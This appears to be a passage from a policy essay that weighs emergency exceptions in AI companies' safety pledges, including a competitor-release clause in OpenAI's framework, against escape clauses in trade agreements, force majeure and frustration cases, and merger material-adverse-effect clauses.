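If the penalty for using the exception is below 10, the signatory uses it constantly. If the penalty is between 10 and 40, the signatory uses it only in emergencies. Above 40, the signatory never uses it, so the first emergency breaks the pledge. If emergencies occur in 10 percent of periods, that pledge has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten periods.

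The cost of abandoning the pledge matters as much as the price of using the exception. If abandonment cost only 8, no price would work, because the company would leave even in normal times to gain 10. If abandonment cost 100, the company would never leave, and it would keep its safeguards even in emergencies if the exception cost more than 60 or didn't exist. The company would then need an exception only when suspending the safeguards was better for other people too.

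In the trade model, an agreement with an escape clause that requires a suitable payment is at least as good for both countries as one without the clause. Nobody has to force a country to pay, because it loses the other's cooperation if it raises its barriers without paying. An international body only has to confirm the payment and tell everyone else. Rosendorff and Milner also argue that governments reach agreements more easily when they know they can escape temporarily.

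Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the same hesitation in exchange-rate policy. Breaking a stronger commitment has worse consequences, and they consider this a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. Karnofsky's second thoughts about the ambition of Anthropic's first policy suggest that AI companies think similarly.

Charging a company to suspend its pledge has a serious limitation as a test of emergencies, because the company will pay whenever suspension is worth more to it than the price. Suspension might be worth 60 to the company if it allows the company to help hospitals during an attack, or to launch a product before its largest customer signs with someone else. The company would pay a price of 25 in either case. Outsiders who want to allow only the first also have to examine the company's reason.

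### Proving that the exception applies

Halac and Yared's main contribution is to let the head office pay to audit the manager's reason. They assume that an audit reveals the project's true need perfectly. If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is what they call a threshold with an escape clause. The manager may spend freely up to a limit. If that limit is far too low for the project, the manager may instead request an audit and receive exactly what the project needs.

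This exception also lets the head office tighten the ordinary limit. Suppose the head office in the example above audits and fully funds every project that needs more than 140. The ordinary limit no longer has to account for those projects, so the best limit for the rest falls from 138 to 128. A manager whose project needs 100 can't get the larger sum by pretending to need 145, because the audit would expose the lie. A well-checked exception can therefore make a pledge stricter in ordinary cases.

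Auditing every manager is never the best policy in this model, however cheap audits are. If audits are more expensive, Halac and Yared find that the head office may prefer to audit only medium-sized requests, which saves money but means accepting some large requests unaudited. This only works if the head office sticks to decisions that look wasteful afterwards. If it can't commit to that, the threshold with an escape clause is again the best rule whenever audits are worth having.

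Germany's limits on public borrowing, for example, include an escape clause. Until 2010, the government could exceed the limits temporarily in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later clause more precisely covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies that are outside the government's control and have a major effect on its finances. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for paying down the extra debt. OpenAI's section 4.3 has no equivalent of either requirement.

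Even a precise clause leaves gaps. Halac and Yared noted in earlier work on public budgets that a constitution can't prescribe the right policy for every possible shock. Governments also don't always use the exceptions they have written. France and Germany abandoned their European budget commitments in 2003 without invoking a formal escape clause.

The budget model assumes that the manager and the head office agree about which projects need the most money and disagree only about how much each should get. This may not hold for an AI company. A race to launch a product could make suspending safeguards extremely valuable to the company just when the public would most want them in place. An audit would then help only if the auditor asked whether suspension was good for the public, not just whether the company was under great pressure.

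### When expecting the exception creates the emergency

An exception can also cause the problem it is meant to solve. In *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses*, Obstfeld (1997) studied governments that promise to fix their currency's value but may change it under stress if they accept a political penalty. He concluded that such a rule, if well designed, can benefit society in principle, but that governments struggle to make it work because their credibility is limited.

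Suppose a devaluation (a cut in the currency's official value) would do the government 20 units of political damage. If nobody expects it, devaluing would bring a benefit of only 10, so the government keeps its promise. But if workers expect it, they demand higher wages to protect themselves from rising prices, which makes the country's exports more expensive and raises unemployment. Devaluing would then bring a benefit of 30, so the government does it. Whichever belief people hold turns out to be correct, so the same exception with the same political penalty can lead to either outcome.

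Something similar could happen to a safety pledge. If customers believe that a company will skip its promised testing period, they may plan their own products around an early release. Keeping the pledge would then let those customers down, which makes the exception more attractive. In the example above, a price of 35 would stop this process, even though 20 would be enough if nobody expected the company to use the exception. Rivals' expectations might have the same effect, depending on how competitors respond to one another.

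Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, under which countries agreed to hold their currencies within set ranges, shows the trade-off. Changing those ranges became harder as members moved towards a single currency. Rosendorff and Milner think this rigidity contributed to instability and to Britain and Italy leaving in 1992. Obstfeld's model suggests that a looser exception might not have been a simple remedy, since people might have come to expect countries to use it.

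### What outsiders can learn from an invocation

When a company invokes an exception, outsiders usually can't see whether there was a real emergency. They can estimate how likely a real emergency was from how often emergencies occur and how often the company invokes the exception without one.

If emergencies occur in 10 percent of periods and the company always invokes the exception during them, 1,000 periods will include 100 honest invocations. If the company also invokes the exception falsely in 5 percent of the 900 normal periods, it adds 45 false invocations, and 69 percent of the 145 total are honest. If it invokes the exception falsely in half of the normal periods, it adds 450 false invocations, and only 18 percent of the total are honest.

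Even fairly rare abuse of an exception makes invoking it much less credible, because normal periods far outnumber emergencies. Suppose emergencies occur in 10 percent of periods. For outsiders to be 90 percent confident that an invocation is honest, the company could invoke the exception falsely in only about 1.2 percent of normal periods. The problem is worse for rarer emergencies. If they occurred in 1 percent of periods and the company invoked the exception falsely in 5 percent of the others, only 17 percent of invocations would be honest. A company that claims an unprecedented emergency therefore needs to provide unusually good evidence.

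The loss a company takes when it invokes the exception affects these numbers too. Suppose that an important launch makes suspension worth 30 instead of 10 in one normal period out of twenty. If invoking the exception means a loss of 25, the company invokes it for those launches, which produces the false-invocation rate of 5 percent. If the loss is 35, the company invokes the exception only in real emergencies, when it would lose even more by abandoning the pledge. In practice nobody knows these values so precisely, but outsiders have good reason to trust an invocation more when the company loses more by making it.

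### Evidence from trade agreements

Trade agreements are a useful test because governments have for decades used several exceptions, some more burdensome to use than others. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade agreement, allowed a country to raise barriers when imports seriously injured one of its industries. The country had to compensate the affected exporters or face equivalent retaliation. Antidumping rules also allowed import duties, without compensation, on the ground that foreign firms were selling at unfairly low prices.

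Governments strongly preferred the less burdensome exception, antidumping. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked the escape clause, Article XIX, only 150 times from 1950 to 1994, but have invoked the antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. In the United States, industries never averaged more than eleven escape-clause filings a year, while antidumping and anti-subsidy filings peaked at 92 a year in the early 1980s.

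This pattern fits the theory, but cost may not explain all of it. Article XIX also required the strictest proof of injury, and unfair pricing may have been more common than sudden injury. The response of trade officials is more telling, because they thought the high cost of Article XIX was driving governments towards less desirable measures, including supposedly voluntary agreements in which exporters limited their own sales. When the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT, its rules banned those agreements and removed the right to retaliate during the first three years of an escape.

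Making an exception burdensome to use won't limit an AI company that has an easier way to get the same result. Section 4.2 of OpenAI's framework may offer a way around section 4.3, and a company that can easily rewrite its pledge can do that instead of using the exception.

The WTO also limits how often a country can use the escape clause. After protecting an industry, a country must wait at least as long as the protection lasted before it can use the clause for that industry again. The trade economists Bagwell and Staiger found that such a limit can make the negotiating governments better off. A country that uses the clause gives up some future flexibility, so it has a reason to save the clause for when it matters.

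Researchers have also tested whether exceptions lead governments to promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, noted that this idea had become popular without much evidence. They treated a domestic antidumping law as a sign that a country could use the trade system's main exception. A government might pass such a law because it already plans to join the WTO, so they modelled the two decisions together. They found that countries with these laws were more likely to join, made tighter tariff commitments and charged lower tariffs.

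This is better evidence for the theory than a simple comparison of countries with and without exceptions, although its strength still depends on how well the analysis separates cause from effect. *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (Baccini, Dür and Elsig, 2014) summarises earlier research which found that more ambitious trade agreements are also more flexible. That could be because flexibility makes ambition possible, or because governments demand more exits when they have to promise more.

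Bigger promises are useful only if governments keep them, so Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016), in *Does Institutional Design Matter?*, examined actual trade. They measured how different regional agreements changed trade, using a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Unrestricted escape clauses made agreements less effective at increasing trade, but adding some restrictions more than made up for this loss. The study supports the models' main prediction quite directly, because it compares restricted exceptions with unrestricted ones.

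### How far the comparison with trade goes

Countries trade with each other every year, so a country that abuses an escape clause has to consider how others will treat it in the future. They can respond by raising their own barriers. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the less a country values future cooperation, the lower the maximum penalty it will accept for using the clause.

An AI company may care much less about the future of its pledge when the pledge matters most. If its managers believe that the next model will decide which company dominates the market, a damaged reputation five years later may seem unimportant. The loss from abandoning the pledge could fall from 40 to 8, and then no exception would stop the company from abandoning it. The public also can't retaliate the way a trading partner can, although customers can leave and governments can regulate.

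Compensation is also harder. A country that protects its steel industry can lower a different tariff to make up for its trading partners' losses, but a company could not make up for the deaths if its poorly protected model helped someone cause a pandemic.

Arms control may be a closer comparison. Rosendorff and Milner found no clauses allowing temporary escape in several major nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, although some allowed a country to withdraw after giving notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Another possible reason is that a country can remove a tariff next year, but may not be able to undo the advantage a rival gains while arms limits are suspended. Pelc, in *Making and bending international rules*, uses a broader notion of exceptions, under which all treaties contain them, and finds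 that designers in very different fields guard against abuse in similar ways. Even so, the nuclear treaties suggest that temporary exceptions are less suitable when a single suspension could do lasting harm.

Trading partners also have time to learn how a country uses its exceptions. In the earlier example, the more honest company would invoke its exception in about 15 percent of periods and the less honest one in 55 percent. After ten or twenty periods, outsiders could usually tell them apart. But an AI company might face only one serious test of its pledge. If outsiders initially thought the company equally likely to be either type, then after a single invocation they should see only a 29 percent chance that the emergency was real.

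## When do courts accept that an outside event excuses a promise?

Escape clauses work best when someone can check whether an emergency is genuine. Judges have been doing this in contract disputes for more than a century. By default, a party must keep a binding promise or pay damages, even if an unexpected event makes the promise much more expensive to keep. Most commercial contracts relax this rule with a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an event outside its control, such as a flood or a war, prevents it from performing.

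The party that wants the excuse has to prove it. Clauses differ, but it usually has to show that:

- the clause covers the event;
- the event was outside its control;
- the event caused its failure to perform;
- it could not reasonably have avoided the failure;
- it notified the other side in time.

Some clauses, and some courts, also require the event to have been unforeseeable.

These tests are useful for judging the exceptions in a safety pledge, even though a pledge is not an ordinary contract. The company in the earlier example has promised thirty days of outside testing before it releases a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. Suppose its pledge includes a standard clause for "fire, flood, war, government orders or other causes beyond our reasonable control". A rival then releases an equally capable model with no protection. The company wants to skip the testing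 because a month's delay would cost it $200 million in sales.

### Whether the clause covers the event

Courts in New York read these clauses narrowly. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987). Kel Kim ran a roller-skating rink in a former supermarket, under a lease that required it to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance per accident. After six years, its insurer declined to renew the policy. Liability insurance was scarce at the time, and Kel Kim could find only half the required coverage. The landlord told it to fix the problem within 30 days or leave.

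The lease excused delays caused by labour disputes, shortages of materials, utility failures, new laws, riots, war, bad weather, acts of God "or other similar causes beyond the control of such party". Losing insurance wasn't on the list, and the court held that the final phrase didn't cover it. General words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind as those listed. The listed events all interfered with the daily running of the rink, whereas the insurance protected the landlord's separate interests while the rink was open.

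Kel Kim wanted to stay in business without providing the protection it had promised someone else. An AI company that wants to release its model without running the tests it promised is in much the same position.

A catch-all phrase can still cover an event that nobody listed, as it did in *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Phillips, an auction house, had guaranteed the art dealer JN at least $5 million for a painting in its May 2020 New York auction. Phillips could terminate the agreement if it had to postpone the auction because of circumstances beyond either side's reasonable control, "including, without limitation", natural disaster, war and terrorist attack.

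When the pandemic arrived, the state banned nearly all nonessential in-person business. The court held that the pandemic and the state's orders together excused Phillips. It didn't need to decide whether a pandemic is a natural disaster, because both the pandemic and the listed events disrupted society on a large scale without being either party's fault. The lawyer Joshua Wurtzel (2022) agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning, which he warned could drastically change how courts interpret such clauses.

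The catch-all in the hypothetical pledge probably wouldn't cover a rival's product launch, which is not much like a fire, a flood or a war because it doesn't close the laboratory or keep the testers at home. OpenAI's section 4.3 avoids this problem by naming the rival's conduct as the trigger.

### Events that everyone could see coming

Courts disagree about whether a foreseeable event can excuse a promise. In *TEC Olmos, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Co.* (2018), Chief Justice Sherry Radack wrote for a divided Texas appeals court about a company that had agreed to start drilling for oil by a deadline or pay $500,000. Oil prices fell sharply, the company's expected source of finance backed out, and it couldn't find another. The contract's force majeure clause listed fire, flood, storm, war and a few other events, and also covered any other cause beyond the company's reasonable control.

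The majority held that this catch-all covered only unforeseeable events. Otherwise, it reasoned, any outside event could excuse a party, even an event both sides had taken into account when they wrote the contract. Both sides accepted that changes in oil prices were foreseeable. The majority also found that a market downturn was not the same kind of event as a fire or a war. But it agreed that a party may rely on an event the clause specifically lists, even if it was foreseeable.

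Justice Harvey Brown dissented, arguing that the contract didn't contain the word "unforeseeable" and that parties who want that limit can easily add the word. Other judges have been stricter than the majority. Radack describes a 1983 federal case in which a gas supplier had to show that its repairs were unforeseeable and infrequent, even though the clause specifically listed repairs.

When a clause does contain the word, courts still have to decide how unlikely the event must have been. Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Shipment and Extension of Shipment clauses in GAFTA contracts* (2026) describes a dispute in which the English High Court did so in July 2026. In February 2023, Inerco had agreed to sell 60,000 tonnes of Ukrainian corn and ship it under a wartime arrangement that required vessel inspections. Russian inspectors then stopped inspecting inbound vessels for about eleven days. There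 had been fourteen stoppages over the 288 days of the arrangement, but thirteen lasted no more than two days.

The court held that an event is unforeseeable if, when the parties signed, its probability was so small that a business could disregard it, even if the event was conceivable. Stoppages in general were clearly foreseeable, but a long one could still be unforeseeable.

A careless rival would not qualify under this test, because METR was already discussing incautious competitors in 2023, when the first frameworks appeared. A company could argue, as Inerco did, that only the extreme version was unforeseeable. For example, it might have expected rivals to cut corners on testing, but not that one would give away a model that could help design new pathogens. This argument is better, but a company whose own pledge discusses dangerous releases by rivals would struggle to make it.

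### Control and cause

The company doesn't control its rival, so it would usually pass the test of control. It could still fail if it created its own difficulty after the event. In *Olam Global Agri Pte Ltd v Holbud Ltd* (Mr Justice Trower, 2025), Olam had agreed to supply corn from either Ukraine or Romania, at its own choice. Russia then invaded Ukraine, and Ukraine's Black Sea ports closed. Two days later, Olam chose one of the closed ports and then claimed force majeure.

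The trade arbitrators rejected the claim because a seller can't choose an unsafe port after the event and then use that choice as its excuse. Olam later won in court, as the law firm Watson Farley & Williams reports, but that appeal was about damages and left this finding in place. An AI company would do something similar if it learned of the rival's release, promised a customer delivery within a week, and then argued that it had no time for thirty days of testing.

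The event must also be the reason the promise was not kept. CMS's *Force majeure clauses and causation* describes an English case, *Classic Maritime v. Limbungan*, in which Limbungan had promised to supply iron ore for shipment from Brazil to Malaysia. In November 2015 a dam at the mine burst and production stopped. But demand for steel had collapsed years earlier, and the freight rates Limbungan had agreed to were by then more than seven times the market rate. The trial judge found that Limbungan would not have supplied the ore even if the dam had held.

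The clause excused failures "resulting from" accidents at the mine, provided that the accidents "directly affect the performance of either party". In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that this wording required Limbungan to prove it would have performed but for the accident. It couldn't, so it owed the shipowner just under $20 million, even though the same accident would have excused a company that had been ready to ship. The result depended on the wording, and *Classic Maritime Inc v Limbungan Makmur SDN BHD*, by 7KBW, the chambers of the shipowner's barristers, notes that parties can write a clause with or without this "but for" requirement.

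Suppose the AI company plans to launch on 1 June but has never hired any testers, and on 25 May its rival releases the unprotected model. Under a clause like Limbungan's, the company could not use that release as an excuse, because it was going to break its pledge anyway. Under OpenAI's section 4.3, if a rival's conduct meets the conditions, OpenAI does not have to show that it would otherwise have kept its safeguards in place.

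A party can satisfy a "but for" test even if it had mixed motives. JN argued that Phillips used the pandemic as a pretext to escape its $5 million guarantee. The Second Circuit held that Phillips's motives were irrelevant because it had a contractual right to terminate. An AI company could likewise welcome a real emergency for commercial reasons and still be within its rights.

### Whether the party could have avoided the failure

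English courts generally require a party to show that it couldn't have avoided the problem through reasonable efforts. The Global Legal Post's *‘A board-level issue’* explains that this is another test of causation. If a party could reasonably have prevented its failure, its own inadequate response caused that failure.

But the party only has to try to keep the promise it actually made. In the UK Supreme Court's *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), MUR was shipping bauxite for RTI, which had to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, which made late payment very likely. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any loss. MUR refused and suspended the shipments, relying on a clause that applied only if "reasonable endeavors" could not overcome the problem.

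The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the arbitrators, who thought MUR should have taken the euros. It held that reasonable endeavours are steps towards performing the contract as written, so a party need not accept a different performance unless the contract clearly requires it. The judges were partly concerned about certainty. Under the arbitrators' approach, businesses would have to work out in every dispute whether a substitute was good enough and whether it did any harm.

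American courts don't always require performance to be impossible before they excuse a promise. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the gas producer Pioneer failed to deliver gas it had promised to the buyer MIECO. The contract's escape clause covered events that "prevent" performance. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2024), writing for a federal appeals court, held that Pioneer did not have to show that delivery had become impossible. 600 Camp's *Force Majeure* (2024) reports that the court accepted that "prevent" could include a significant hindrance. The case went back to the trial court, which ruled for Pioneer in October 2025. The storm had cut Pioneer's production in the region to nearly zero, and the company had made reasonable efforts to limit the effects (Hall, 2025).

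The AI company would fail even this more generous test. The storm left Pioneer with almost no gas, but after the rival's release the company still has the same model, testers and thirty days, so it can keep its pledge by waiting.

The English rule about substitutes suits traders better than it suits the public. Suppose a fire destroyed the testers' laboratory and the company could complete only ten days of testing. People at risk from the model would much rather have those ten days, or a release limited to a few trusted customers, than no substitute at all. Under the Supreme Court's approach, the company would owe neither unless its pledge clearly required a substitute. OpenAI's section 4.3 does include something of this kind, because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival.

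### Notice in time

A party with a valid excuse can still lose it by giving notice too late. Inerco's contract for Ukrainian corn required notice within seven days of the event. The inspections stopped on about 7 May, and Inerco gave notice on 16 May. A trade appeal board still awarded Inerco about $3.12 million because it thought late notice could count if the delay didn't harm the buyer. Clyde & Co report that the High Court held that the deadline applied whether or not the buyer was harmed.

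The court sent the question of whether Inerco had missed the deadline back to the arbitrators, because the answer depended on when the event began. It might have begun on 7 May, when inspections stopped, or on 9 May, when it became clear that this stoppage was unusually long. If it began on 9 May, the notice was just in time.

A pledge with a seven-day deadline would raise the same difficulty. A rival's release might be public on Monday, but outsiders could need three weeks to find out that its safeguards don't work. If the seven days started on Monday, an honest company might lose its exception before it had checked the facts, but if they started when the company felt sure, it could largely choose the date. OpenAI's clause avoids this only because it sets no deadline.

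### Why higher cost is rarely enough

The company's real complaint is that waiting would cost it $200 million. Courts seldom accept this kind of excuse, because one of the main reasons people make contracts is to manage changes in cost. Radack quotes an earlier Texas decision about a pipeline company that had agreed to buy gas for twenty years and wanted to stop after the market fell. The court refused to release it, pointing out that people often sign long-term contracts because prices are uncertain.

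In the drilling case, the company told the court that the expected return on the $4.8 million project had fallen to "essentially zero", but it still owed the $500,000. The same reasoning applies especially to a safety pledge, which matters most when keeping it is expensive.

A party whose contract has no suitable clause can use general legal doctrines, but these are also narrow. Under the doctrine of impossibility, the New York Court of Appeals excuses a party only when the subject of the contract, or the means of performing it, no longer exists. The party must also have been unable to foresee the event or guard against it in the contract. Kel Kim's defense failed because it could have foreseen trouble with insurance when it signed the lease.

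American law on the sale of goods uses a somewhat looser test called impracticability. It can excuse a seller when an event upsets a basic assumption behind the contract and makes performance impracticable. A higher price alone does not usually meet this test either. Radack quotes a federal court's explanation that performance must have become "vitally different" from what the parties anticipated.

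The rival's release does not change what thirty days of testing involves, so the company's excuse would fail under both doctrines and under its own clause.

### Choosing a wider exception

A defender of competitor clauses could reply that a company can still write a wider exception. Even the majority in the drilling case accepted that parties may list a foreseeable event and rely on it. A clause can also protect a party against a risk before anything has prevented performance. In 2026 the English Court of Appeal held that a clause allowed shipowners to refuse to load Russian oil because of the risk of sanctions. Shirley, of the barristers' group Quadrant Chambers, calls it a risk avoidance clause.

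This reply is correct but incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic both address rivals' conduct openly, so neither has to argue that a competitor's carelessness is unforeseeable, like a flood. But a foreseeable event may also be likely. If there is a 70 percent chance that some rival will release an unprotected model within a year, a pledge that lapses when this happens has at most a 30 percent chance of lasting the year. Such a pledge is a much weaker promise than one with an ordinary force majeure clause, even if the two look alike.

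### When the promise has lost its purpose

A company can also argue that keeping its pledge is still possible but has become pointless. Contract law recognises a similar excuse, called frustration of purpose. In the standard example, someone hires a room to watch a royal procession that never takes place. The tenant can still pay for the room and sit in it, but there is nothing to see. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Defenses of impossibility of performance and frustration of purpose* describes this doctrine as potentially broader than impossibility, but limited to cases where an event means performing would make little sense.

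This is the company's best argument. It promised the tests to keep a novice from getting help with a biological weapon. If the rival's model gives that help to anyone who downloads it, a novice who can't get it from the company will use the rival's model instead. The tests would then cost the company $200 million and protect almost nobody.

The argument is weaker if the rival offers its model only through its own website. The rival could repair the safeguards next week, or a government could order it to stop, and the company's untested model might then be the only unprotected one left. If people have already downloaded the rival's model, the argument is stronger because nobody can recall the copies. Even then, the company's model might be easier to use, or better at the steps where the rival's fails. The pledge would also still serve some of its purposes, such as pressing the company's own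 staff to build safeguards and setting an example to other rivals.

The procession case also differs from a safety pledge because the tenant who asks to be excused is the person for whom the room has become useless. A safety pledge protects the public, but the company asks to be excused, and it would save $200 million if everyone agreed that the protection no longer mattered.

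## How do merger contracts divide the risk that circumstances change?

Merger contracts specify in unusual detail who bears the loss when an event makes the deal less worthwhile. Months can pass between the day a buyer agrees to purchase a company (the target) and the day the sale closes, and the target's business may get worse before then. Nearly all large merger contracts therefore contain a material adverse effect (MAE) clause, also called a material adverse change (MAC) clause. It lets the buyer withdraw without payment if the target suffers serious and lasting damage.

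Like an AI company that wants to suspend its safeguards, the buyer has promised to do something it no longer wants to do.

### How the clause is built

Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, use Pfizer's 2009 agreement to buy the drug company Wyeth as a typical example. Its MAE clause has three layers:

- a general definition, which covers material harm to the target's business or finances;
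- a list of carve-outs, which remove events that affect everyone, such as a recession, a change in the law or trouble across the drug industry;
- an exception to the carve-outs, which puts an event back to the extent that it harms the target disproportionately compared with other companies in its industry.

Suppose a recession cuts a software company's profits by 40 percent. If its competitors' profits fall by about as much, the carve-out applies and the buyer must go ahead with the purchase. If theirs fall by only 10 percent, the buyer can argue that the extra harm is a material adverse effect.

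Most large merger contracts list war and terrorism among the carve-outs, so the buyer has to complete the purchase despite them, whereas force majeure clauses often list both as excuses for not performing.

Miller, in *The Economics of Deal Risk*, sorted the risks into four kinds, which a Delaware judge later adopted:

| Kind of risk | Example | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic | A recession | The buyer, except for disproportionate harm |
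| Agreement | Customers leave because they dislike the buyer | The buyer |
| Indicator | The target's share price falls | The buyer, although it may rely on whatever caused the fall |
| Business | The target's factory fails an inspection | The seller |

### How much damage, and for how long

Delaware law governs many merger contracts, and the state's Court of Chancery has decided most of the leading cases. In 2001, Tyson Foods tried to abandon its purchase of the meat producer IBP, whose quarterly earnings had fallen 64 percent from a year earlier. The court ordered Tyson to complete the deal. It read the clause as protection against unknown events that substantially threaten the target's long-term earning power, and held that a "short-term hiccup in earnings should not suffice".

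In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the buyer had a much weaker case. Earnings at Huntsman, a chemical company, had fallen 3 percent in 2007 and were forecast to fall a further 7 percent in 2008. The ruling's more important holding was that the party trying to escape the deal must prove that a material adverse effect (MAE) has occurred, unless the contract clearly provides otherwise. The judge applied this rule even though the contract made the absence of an MAE a condition of closing, which might suggest that Huntsman had to prove that none had occurred.

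No buyer won such a case in Delaware until *Akorn v. Fresenius* in 2018, according to the law firm Kramer Levin. Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in April 2017 to buy the American drug maker Akorn for $4.75 billion, as Mintz's *Delaware Court Finds “Material Adverse Effect” Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement* (2018) reports. New competitors then entered the markets for Akorn's main drugs. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell 55 percent in 2017, a much worse result than its peers had, and the decline showed no sign of ending after a full year.

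Fresenius also discovered that much of the data behind Akorn's regulatory filings was unreliable. The judge estimated that this problem would reduce Akorn's value by about $900 million, or 21 percent of the $4.3 billion Fresenius had agreed to pay for its shares. He found that both the collapse in earnings and the regulatory problem were serious enough to release Fresenius, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision that December.

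Akorn's business had deteriorated for a year, whereas IBP had suffered a bad quarter. Delaware judges have never set a percentage at which a loss becomes material, but these cases suggest that even a very large drop won't qualify unless the buyer can show that it will last.

### Losses that everyone shares

In September 2019, a subsidiary of the South Korean firm Mirae agreed to buy fifteen American luxury hotels from AB Stable for $5.8 billion. The pandemic then stopped travel, and the hotels lost most of their guests. In *AB Stable v. MAPS* (2020), the court held that the buyer could not use the MAE clause because the pandemic fell within a carve-out for "natural disasters or calamities".

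The buyer still got out of the deal, because AB Stable had broken a separate promise to run the hotels as it had in the past. It had closed two of them, sharply reduced services at the others and laid off or furloughed more than 5,000 people. These may have been sensible responses to an emergency, but the contract required the buyer's consent, which AB Stable had not obtained in advance. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 2021.

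*Bardy v. Hill-Rom* (2021) involved a shock that hit only a small part of an industry. Hill-Rom had agreed to pay $375 million for Bardy, whose only product was a heart-monitoring patch. According to Mayer Brown's *MAE* (2021), Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, then cut its payment rate for the patch by 86 percent. The court still ordered Hill-Rom to buy the company because Hill-Rom had not proved that the low rate would last.

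The cut also fell within a carve-out for changes in health-care law. Hill-Rom argued that the cut had hurt Bardy disproportionately, which was clearly true relative to the whole medical-device industry. But the contract called for a comparison with similarly situated companies, and the court found only one, which the cut had also hurt badly. Whether a loss counts as shared can therefore depend on the comparison group.

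The baseline for measuring a change can be just as important. In 2007, a group of investors agreed to buy the student lender Sallie Mae. Under the contract, changes to student-loan law counted towards an MAE only if they were worse for the company than the proposals it had already disclosed. Congress passed a harsher law, and the investors tried to back out of the deal. According to Choi and Triantis, Sallie Mae wanted to count only the difference between the new law and the disclosed proposals, which would have to be material by itself. The investors wanted to measure the harm against the situation before the proposals. The judge found Sallie Mae's reading intuitive but remarked that the parties could easily have written it into the contract. They settled before a ruling.

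### Excuses that the buyer helped to create

Hexion hired advisers to assess whether its merger with Huntsman would leave the combined company insolvent, a finding that would have given Hexion another way out of the deal. The judge reprimanded Hexion for choosing and influencing its experts to get the opinion it wanted.

The court went further in *Snow Phipps v. KCAKE* (2021). In March 2020, the investment firm Kohlberg agreed to buy DecoPac, a seller of cake decorations, for $550 million. DecoPac's sales fell sharply when the pandemic began. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Delaware Chancery’s Rejection of MAE Claim for Covid Effects* (2021) recounts that sales had begun to recover in the two weeks before Kohlberg withdrew, and that nobody was forecasting a sustained decline. The court found no material adverse effect (MAE).

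Kohlberg also argued that the sellers couldn't force it to complete the purchase, because the contract allowed this only if its loans were available, and they weren't. The court rejected this argument under the prevention doctrine, which stops a party from relying on the failure of a condition if that party helped cause the failure. According to Cooley (2021), another law firm, the test was whether Kohlberg had "materially contributed" to the loss of the loans. It had, partly by demanding better terms from its lenders, so the court treated the condition as met and ordered Kohlberg to buy the company.

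The sellers didn't have to prove that the lenders would certainly have paid if Kohlberg had behaved well. A party can therefore lose its excuse by contributing to an event that might have happened anyway, which makes the doctrine stricter than the "but for" test that defeated Limbungan's force majeure claim.

The court still acts against this kind of conduct. In March 2025 it ordered Nano Dimension, a maker of 3D printers, to complete its purchase of a rival, Desktop Metal, after finding that Nano had delayed the national-security approval the deal needed.

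### Settling without a verdict

Buyers almost never win in court on a material adverse effect (MAE) clause, but invoking one can still change what they pay. In 2007, the investment firm Lone Star claimed an MAE after Accredited Home Lenders, a mortgage lender it had agreed to buy, disclosed that it might not survive. They settled, and Lone Star paid $11.75 a share instead of $15.10, a cut of 22 percent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, USA Networks used a similar claim to replace its planned purchase of a travel company with a $20 million investment.

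Denis and Macias (2013), in *Material Adverse Change Clauses and Acquisition Dynamics*, studied 755 acquisitions announced between 1998 and 2005. They found that adverse events were the underlying cause of 69 percent of terminations and 80 percent of renegotiations. The renegotiations changed the price by an average of about 15 percent. Denis updated the research during the pandemic and found an average cut of 10.1 percent, according to Analysis Group's *Risk Allocation and Material Adverse Events in Merger Deals*.

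These figures describe why deals changed, but they don't show that a court would have found an MAE in each case. A seller may accept a lower price to avoid a year of litigation even if it would probably win. The buyer's threat to claim an MAE is much weaker when a carve-out plainly covers the event, which helps explain why the pandemic gave buyers less leverage than many people expected.

Denis and Macias also compared contracts with many carve-outs to contracts with few, which make it easier for the buyer to leave. When there were fewer carve-outs, the target's shares traded further below the offer price, a sign that investors doubted the deal would close. Buyers in these deals also offered higher premiums over the market price. This is consistent with buyers paying for a wider exit, although the targets may have differed in other ways. By contrast, a company that adds a wide exception to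 a safety pledge doesn't have to pay the public for it.

### Why the seller carries its own risks

Merger contracts can make the buyer bear the risk of a recession, which neither side can prevent. Gilson and Schwartz (2004), in *Understanding Macs*, explain the division of risk through incentives. The seller runs the target until closing, but the buyer will get most of the benefit from preparing for the merger, so the seller's managers might not bother, for example, to persuade key engineers to stay. A contract can't list every such effort, so it gives the seller a reason to make them by letting the buyer cancel if the business loses too much value.

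Letting the buyer cancel over a recession would not improve anyone's effort, because the seller can't prevent a recession. Gilson and Schwartz argue that the buyer is also better able to bear such losses. If the buyer could leave whenever markets fell, the seller could lose the deal at an especially bad time, however well it had run the business. Gilson and Schwartz's preliminary evidence from merger contracts fits this explanation.

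### Why sophisticated parties keep the words vague

"Material" is a vague word for a contract worth billions. After both the 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis, lawyers recommended numerical triggers, such as a specified fall in earnings or the loss of a customer that accounts for 20 percent of sales, but merger contracts barely changed.

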